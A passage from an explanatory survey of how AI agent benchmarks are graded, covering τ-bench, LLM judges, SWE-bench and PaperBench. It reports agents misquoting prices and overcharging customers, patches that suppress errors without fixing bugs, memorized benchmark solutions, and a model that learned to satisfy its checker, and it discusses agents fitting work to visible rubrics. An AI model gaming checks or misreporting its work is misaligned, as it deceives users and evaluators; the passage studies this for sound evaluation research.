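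*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain and a generator that assembles tasks from small components. It also tied the simulated customer's behavior more closely to the state of the environment. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that airline and retail runs still have to pass two rule-based checks, one on the database and one on what the agent told the customer. τ³-bench, cited in *Prefix Executability* (2026), extends the series to knowledge and voice.

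### The agent that does nothing

In some tasks, the right outcome is an unchanged database. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. If the annotation also doesn't require any particular text in the agent's replies, an agent can pass without doing or saying anything.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this with an agent that returns only empty responses and another that outputs all the data, so its output probably contains any required text. The last row of the table gives Yao and colleagues' approximate results for GPT-4o.

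| Agent | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty responses | 38% | 6.0% |
| All the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 61% |

The silent agent passed 19 airline tasks and about seven retail tasks. An agent that output the data passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks, presumably ones in which the customer only wants information.

A real agent can fail the 19 airline tasks that the silent agent passes, because the customer may press for a change and an agent that gives in alters the database. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 language models on the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 30% and GPT-4.1 scored 16%, both below the silent agent's 38%. GPT-4.1 passed only 8 tasks, so it must have failed at least 11 of the 19 that the silent agent passes, either by making a change it shouldn't have or because the run broke down. Claude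 Opus 4.1 passed 27, so it passed at least 8 tasks that the silent agent fails.

These tasks therefore test whether an agent can refrain from changing the database. But an agent that looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses leaves the database in the same state as one that never replies. The text check could distinguish them only if the annotation required the agent to say something.

The version that Cao and colleagues tested for their March 2026 paper still had this weakness. In one run, a customer wanted to move three passengers to business class if the upgrade cost less than $1,000 extra. It cost far more, so the correct outcome was no change. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, quoted a new total of $1,197, which was the price for one passenger. The price for three was $3,591. The customer accepted, and the simulation ended the conversation before the agent could make the change. The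 run passed because the database had not changed.

### Successes that contain violations

A run can also get false credit even when the agent makes exactly the right changes to the database. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer wanted to upgrade a ticket to economy. Mistral-Large-3 said this would cost $69, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The final database matched the target, which included the upgrade and the gift card payment. The task required no text, so the program had nothing to check the quoted price against.

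Cao and colleagues looked for such cases by giving GPT-5 the full transcript, the policy and the task's reference information. Besides efficiency and tone, the judge had to answer six questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about what it had done match its tool calls?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
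- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions, or explain why it couldn't?

A single "no" meant that the run contained a violation. The last column below is the source of the range of 27 to 78%.

| Agent | Domain | Runs that passed | Passed without a violation | Passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
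| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Excluding runs with violations also changes the agents' ranking. Mistral beats Kimi in retail on the official score but falls behind it when only successes without violations count.

The violations range from serious to debatable. One agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still handed the customer over to a human colleague as a Gold member. A more debatable violation was a statement about who may cancel, which was listed because it didn't refer to the policy. All violations count equally, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge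 as a limitation.

### How far to trust GPT-5's verdicts

Cao and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. For two kinds of violation, unnecessary tool calls and forbidden actions, a program tested whether the agent had done something missing from the annotated list. It confirmed 215 of 238 reports (90%). For the other kinds, people checked a random sample of 150 assessments and agreed with 134 (89%). Finally, they checked all 131 airline successes in which the judge had reported a violation and confirmed 124 (95%).

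These checks mostly measure how often a reported violation is real. They provide little evidence about violations the judge missed, since nobody searched the airline successes where it had reported none. If it missed many, the true rates are higher. GPT-5 also graded its own runs and found the fewest violations there. That may well be accurate, as GPT-5 was the best agent on most measures, but a judge that was lenient toward its own style of answer would produce the same pattern. A second judge from another company would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

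The people reviewing the 131 runs also knew that the judge had flagged all of them, so they may have deferred to it, as Rosset and colleagues' annotators may have.

Some details in the published cases look wrong. In the upgrade case, Cao and colleagues say that the customer had paid $161 and that the agent invented an original price of $131. But the system charged $209 for the new $340 ticket, so it must also have used $131 as the original price. In two runs of another task, the agents told the customer that insurance can't be added after booking. The analysis treats this as correct in GPT-5's run but as a false statement about the policy in Mistral's. Neither detail changes the verdict on its run, since the agent in the upgrade case still charged three times the agreed amount and Mistral's agent also made up a flight. But they suggest that the counts for each type of violation are less reliable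 than the count of runs with at least one violation.

Other studies, including *Willful Disobedience*, also found violations in these domains, though they defined violations differently. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tasks together with checks on the agent's sequence of actions and uses a logic solver to validate them. It ran six models five times each on 285 tasks, some in the airline and retail domains. None of the models reached very high compliance. This supports the general finding but can't confirm the range of 27 to 78%, because the tasks and models were different.

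Nearly all of the false credit in these runs comes from missing evidence, because the program searches the conversation only for the required texts.

### A judge with hidden criteria and a list of changes

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model both kinds of evidence. The benchmark, from Apple, has 258 tasks in simulated apps for email, notes, shopping and so on. A simulated user takes the customer's place and sends photos, charts and screenshots that the agent has to read to know what to do. The agent can choose from 511 tools.

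The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did little better than chance in Advani's test even with the task specification. Here it receives:

- the completion criteria, which the agent never sees
- the conversation
- the agent's tool calls and their results
- the changes to the databases
- the images.

The changes are differences between the databases before and after the run. They show what the agent did, and the judge has to use the criteria to decide whether it was right. A program calculates a separate score, Entity F1, by pairing each actual change with the most similar one on a list of expected changes and giving partial credit. The judge's instructions don't include that list as an input.

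To decide whether a change matters, the judge applies five tests, and a run must pass all of them. The agent must have carried out the main action, met every detail in the criteria, used its tools validly, caused no side effects and given correct information. Under the judge's instructions, a paraphrased email passes, as does a number within 1% of the right one. An extra database write normally fails the run, but a made-up value in a field that the app requires does not count as a side effect. The judge may not rely on the agent's claims, much as VeriCUA can't use asserted evidence to confirm a requirement.

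The criteria and images matter most when the agent takes the right action with the wrong data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to copy a chip's part number from a screenshot into a note. It wrote "xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e", but the screenshot showed "xcku3p-ffva676-1-e". The app saved the note without an error, and the list of changes contains a new note with a plausible part number. The judge can tell that the number is wrong only from the criteria or the image. Of the 132 runs that Opus failed, the judge attributed 70 to errors of this general kind, where the agent completed the main action but got information wrong.

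The two scores often disagree. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a lower Entity F1 than the small Qwen 3.5-4B (0.62 against 0.64), yet the judge passed 36% of its runs and only 12% of Qwen's. Partial credit explains some of this, because a run with one wrong digit can come very close to the expected state and still fail.

### Agreement with three experts

Three experts independently labeled the same 100 runs, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.78. By majority vote, 44 runs succeeded and 56 failed.

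| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: success | 32 | 12 |
| Experts: failure | 2 | 54 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 86% of the runs (kappa 0.71). Its precision was 94% and its false positive rate was 3.6%, but it rejected 27% of the successful runs. Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet as the judge from three candidates partly because it agreed best with human experts. If they used the same runs to choose the judge and to report its accuracy, these figures slightly overstate its accuracy.

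The rejected successes affect the benchmark's main result, that even the best model completes fewer than half of the tasks. The judge gives Claude Opus 4.5 a success rate of 48.8%. Correcting for the judge's error rates, as with Fara-7B's score earlier, raises this to about 65%. This estimate is rough because the sample has only 44 successes and the judge may be more or less strict with Opus than with other agents. Ma and colleagues describe the reported rates as a lower bound.

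The experts saw exactly what the judge saw, so, as with the web annotators, their agreement with the judge can't reveal errors caused by evidence that both lacked. For example, the judge's instructions say that if a task is to delete a record and the agent doesn't find it, the judge should check whether the record exists before blaming the agent. But the judge receives only the changes to the databases, which don't include a record that nobody touched. If the agent searched badly and found nothing, the judge and the experts could both conclude that there was nothing to delete.

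Ma and colleagues also had two other models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5-397B, grade all the runs. The rankings of the agents hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). This makes it unlikely that Sonnet's grades are biased toward Claude agents, but all three judges could be missing the same evidence. Testing for this would require experts who can open the full databases.

### When the target is wrong

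All of this assumes that the hidden reference is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks in MM-ToolSandBox, including the criteria and the expected changes, and a language model filtered out weak ones. Ma and colleagues then tested 300 of the remaining tasks by giving an agent the criteria, the expected changes and the list of tools. If the agent still failed, the task needed attention. Human reviewers then inspected the tasks, corrected about 50 and discarded 42.

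Almost a third of the tasks were therefore still faulty after automatic filtering. The most common correction was to add a record that should have existed at the start, such as a contact the user mentions, so not every faulty task had a wrong target. An agent that is given the answer is good at finding tasks that can't be completed, but it will also reach a target that doesn't match what the user asked for. Only the reviewers could catch that mismatch. Each of them checked a separate set of 100 tasks, so nobody measured how many faults a second reviewer would have found.

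Cao and colleagues say they found few faulty tasks in τ-bench but give no rate. They also examined only runs that had passed, so they could not have found false rejections, which are the usual result of a target that is too narrow.

One of their airline tasks shows how an agent can fail for taking a valid alternative when there is only one target. A customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change the date, then to add insurance. The agent should refuse all three, so the target is an unchanged database. GPT-5 refused them and offered to book a new flight instead, which the policy allows. The simulated customer chose a $186 flight and confirmed it, but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the run passed. With one more turn, the agent would have booked the flight and failed.

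Mistral-Large-3 also passed this task. It promised to cancel the ticket and add a $100 certificate, both against the policy, and the conversation ended before it could do either.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a target include every state a successful run could produce. That works when there are two or three, but here the target would have to cover every flight the customer might have chosen. The task also has two written requirements, that the agent not cancel the original reservation and not change its flight. The new booking would have passed a check of these requirements, but it fails the full database comparison. An agent that never answered the customer would also have passed that check.

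## Reference solutions and hidden rubrics: coding and research-replication agents

A target database works when a task has one right end result. Many coding and research tasks have no single right result, so their benchmarks give the grader a worked solution, a set of hidden tests or a long hidden rubric. A judge with a worked solution only has to decide whether the agent's work does the same job, without solving the task itself.

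### What an answer key does for a judge

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured this gain on answers to questions, not on agent runs. The judge can see the whole answer and only the reference changes, so the experiment isolates the reference's effect. Six models each answered 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, and 160 new questions on business and finance. Analysts labeled the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, or with one written by a human expert.

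The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, separately for questions the judge could and could not answer correctly.

| Judge | Could answer: none / own / human reference | Could not answer: none / own / human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
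| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |

When a judge could not answer a question, its verdicts on that question were little better than chance, and a reference it wrote itself barely helped. A human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81. With human references, even the small Qwen model agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own references.

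Strictly speaking, the judges without a reference had all the evidence they needed, because a perfect reasoner could work out the area of a triangle from the question alone. The reference helped by giving the judge an answer it could not work out itself.

A wrong reference can mislead a judge. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. When the team deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct answers, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. GPT-4o's references worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct.

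The analysts also had the human references when they labeled the answers, so an unnoticed error in one could mislead analyst and judge alike.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often stick to their own beliefs when a reference contradicts them. The paper treats this as a failure because the judge's job is to compare the answer with the reference. But Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges overrule a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. Overruling is useful only if the judge is more reliable than the reference, which is unlikely on questions the judge can't answer.

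A reference improves a judge's accuracy less when a request has many good responses. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a reference to one standard judging prompt raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to 74.0%. The paper's own method also raised agreement among the judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

### The same patches with and without the reference

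A software bug can have many good fixes too. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of code changes). It does not see the reference patch that the project accepted or the tests that came with it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of tests that grade a patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass afterward. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

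Running the tests requires a working installation of each project, so researchers have tried using language models to predict the outcome. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, gave Claude 3 Opus different evidence about the same patches. An agent called Code Droid had written them for the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, and the real test results served as the correct verdicts. The published scores imply these counts:

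| What the judge had besides the agent's changes | Successes accepted (of 94) | Failures accepted (of 206) | Correct verdicts (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 88 | 188 (91%) | 106 |
| Issue text and hints on how to fix it | 79 | 151 (73%) | 134 |
| Reference patch | 72 | 81 (39%) | 197 |
| Hidden tests, as text only | 81 | 154 (75%) | 133 |

With only the issue text, the judge accepted nearly every patch. Adding the reference patch cut the number of unsuccessful patches it accepted by more than half, but it also rejected 16 more of the successful ones. This is probably because it now had to decide whether two patches were equivalent, and an agent may fix the same bug in a different place. Even with the reference, the judge was right on fewer than 206 of the 300 patches, the number it would have gotten right by rejecting them all.

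Showing the judge the text of the hidden tests helped much less than showing it the reference patch. To use the tests, the judge had to work out what the code would do if it ran. It also lacked some of the evidence, because it saw only the changed functions and the tests. In another version, which showed the patch with the surrounding code, the judge accepted 94% of the failures.

Yadavally and colleagues recommend asking the judge about each test separately and accepting a patch only if the judge expects every test to pass. They report an F1 of 82.1% for this method, far higher than for the others. But the scores reported for this method imply that 69% of the cases were successes, compared with 31% in the table. At that rate, a judge that accepted every patch would have an F1 of 81.6%, so the method's advantage could come almost entirely from the higher share of successes.

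Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and newer judges can explore the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), the judge had the agent's patch, the reference patch, the hidden tests and the full repository, but could not run anything. One of the main errors that remained with Claude Opus 4.5 was assuming what a function did instead of tracing it, even though it could read the function. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which tests repairs of security flaws, found that judges agreed with the results of running the code about 80% of the time. They sometimes rejected a working patch because it looked different from the reference.

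### Patches that pass but are wrong

These comparisons assume the test results are correct. Li, who tested judges that saw only the patch, also counts a patch as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, without a human check. But the tests can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

A test can check only the behavior that its author thought of. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, cite three audits that found functionally incorrect patches among those that passed benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Their own study, at Google, covers bugs reported by sanitizers, which are tools that detect faults such as reading uninitialized memory while a program runs. An agent wrote 115 patches that all made the failing test pass. Three engineers reviewed each patch, and they rejected 71 (62%).

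That figure overstates how many patches left the bug in place, because the rubrics the engineers used could also specify where a fix belonged or which coding style to use. On a larger set of 504 passing patches, a language-model judge rejected 219. About 61% of its reasons concerned such requirements, and 27% concerned patches that missed the root cause, for example by suppressing the sanitizer's error. The patches also had to pass only the test that reproduced the bug, which is less demanding than passing SWE-bench's full set of tests.

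Shi and colleagues then compared three kinds of reference for the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The counts follow from their published scores.

| Reference | Valid patches accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | 37 | 29 (41%) | 0.39 |
| Rubric drafted by a model | 29 | 19 (27%) | 0.38 |
| The same rubric after human editing | 41 | 22 (31%) | 0.57 |

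The model drafted each rubric from the bug report and the reference patch, and often turned incidental features of that patch into requirements. Engineers edited 44 of the 50 drafts. In 31 they removed unnecessary constraints, such as requiring minimal changes, and in 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the reference patch would meet. With the edited rubrics, the judge accepted 12 more valid patches and 3 more invalid ones.

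The edited rubrics have an advantage in this comparison because the engineers who set the correct labels also used them. But without a shared rubric, engineers agreed too little to set reliable labels. In an earlier trial on 52 patches, agreement among three engineers who each wrote their own rubric was low, with a kappa of 0.31. Three new engineers who shared edited rubrics reached 0.66 on the same patches.

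### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Reporting scores on this set soon became standard for AI companies releasing new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped doing so. It had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

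- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the issue never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra functionality that the issue did not describe.
- The other 7 had various other flaws.

One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but gives its function another name fails before any test of its behavior can run. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one to the agent.

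The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that solved all but these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near that level, a higher score may mostly reflect luck with unfair tests or prior knowledge of them.

OpenAI found evidence that models already knew some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software in question. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce reference patches or exact wording from some of the problems.

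So the reference solution was no longer fully hidden, and the unfair tests favored models that had seen it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorized solutions in that benchmark, and no model could produce a complete reference patch word for word. Establishing whether SWE-bench Pro's tests are fairer would take a separate audit.

### Replicating a research paper

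Tests are even harder to write when the task is to repeat a whole research project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and asked them to write code from scratch that reproduces the results. The agent gets the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. The agent may browse the web but not use the authors' code.

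The privileged reference is a rubric that the team at OpenAI developed with one of each paper's authors, at a cost of many tens of hours per paper. Each rubric is a tree. Its top node is the replication as a whole, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller parts, down to 8,316 yes-or-no criteria across the 20 papers. Every node has a weight. If a node's children have scores sᵢ and weights wᵢ, its own score is

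s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

and the score at the top is the result for the paper.

When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its code to a new machine and run it there. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then grades each criterion separately. The judge always gets the paper and the clarifications, and sometimes extra notes that the agent never saw. The rest of its evidence depends on the type of criterion. F1 in the last column measures the judge's agreement with human graders, and random grading scores between 0.45 and 0.48.

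| Type | Example | What the judge sees of the agent's work | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | There is code to generate and score a model's predictions | Documentation, source code, run script | 0.72 |
| Execution | The evaluation ran and recorded its scores | The same, plus the log of the new run | 0.82 |
| Result match | The scores show that removing one component makes the method worse | Documentation, run script, log and new output files | 0.94 |

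The judge did best where the log and output files show the answer directly, and worst where it had to decide from source code alone whether the code was right, much like the judges that read SWE-bench's tests without running them. It may also miss a relevant file, because when a submission is too long, it ranks the files and reads only the top ten.

Overall, o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost about $830 per paper instead of $66, and GPT-4o scored 0.73. These figures come from only five partial replications, which people made from scratch or by modifying the paper's original code, so the judge may do better or worse on agents' submissions. Starace and colleagues treat the human grades as correct, so we can't tell from the comparison how many of the judge's errors were debatable.

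Running the code makes a large difference to the verdict. An agent built on o1 earned 43.3% of the available credit for code development, 4.5% for execution and nothing for matching results. A cheaper version of the benchmark, which grades the code without running it, gave the same kind of agent 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). These are early-2025 agents, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do, but they show that code can read well and still fall far short when it is run.

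The new run also exposes results that an agent typed into a file by hand, since the judge looks for files that the run created or changed. It would not automatically expose a program that prints the paper's numbers without computing them. The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades result criteria, so it could catch such a program only through the script, the log or the criteria about code.

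### Hidden requirements the agent could not know

The type-hint patch fails because the agent lacked a function name that the judge's reference requires. In such cases, the judge has the evidence it needs and applies its reference correctly, but it records a good run as a failure.

The harm from unfair hidden requirements depends on how the benchmark combines requirements into a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 20 hidden requirements and that each has an independent 2% chance of being unfair, meaning the agent could not have known it. The chance that at least one is unfair is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If a run has to meet every requirement, as in SWE-bench, about a third of otherwise perfect runs fail. If the score is an equally weighted average, as it could be in PaperBench, an otherwise perfect run loses 2% of the score on average.

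Showing the agent everything would solve this problem, but Starace and colleagues hide their rubrics so that agents can't fit their work to the grading criteria. An agent that could read the execution criterion in the table might write a file of scores without running a proper evaluation. Even an honest agent could skip any part of the paper that the rubric leaves out. Visible tests carry the same risk, since a patch can return the expected values without fixing the bug. The danger is greater when the verdicts serve as training rewards, as with the model that learned to write "python" to satisfy its checker.

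A benchmark can avoid much of the conflict by publishing what it requires and hiding only how it checks. The issue about type hints could have mentioned `get_annotation` without revealing the tests, and the mathematical task could have described all three bugs. PaperBench's clarifications serve this purpose for research papers. One of its criteria requires a network to sort rewards into exactly 32 bins, which is fair only if the paper or the clarifications give that number.

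This separation is harder to maintain in a rubric, where the requirement and the check are often the same sentence. Another option is to remove requirements that don't matter. Shi and colleagues' engineers did this, which let the judge accept more valid patches without showing the agent anything. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model writes the rubric after exploring the repository, without access to the reference patch or hidden tests. The model can still write bad requirements, but it can't copy a function name that exists only in the developers' fix.

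Reviewers don't reliably find every unfair requirement in advance. The problems that OpenAI's engineers rejected in 2026 had all passed a review by three experts in 2024. The auditors used repeated failures by strong agents to decide which problems to check, but once models have memorized the solutions, they may pass the unfair tests, so auditors could miss them.

Reference solutions are also hard to hide from agents when they are public. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources. They detect this by searching the agent's logs for banned addresses, which can't reveal what a model remembers from training. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, and points to its benchmark GDPVal, where trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. It acknowledges that this takes far more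 resources than running a set of tests.
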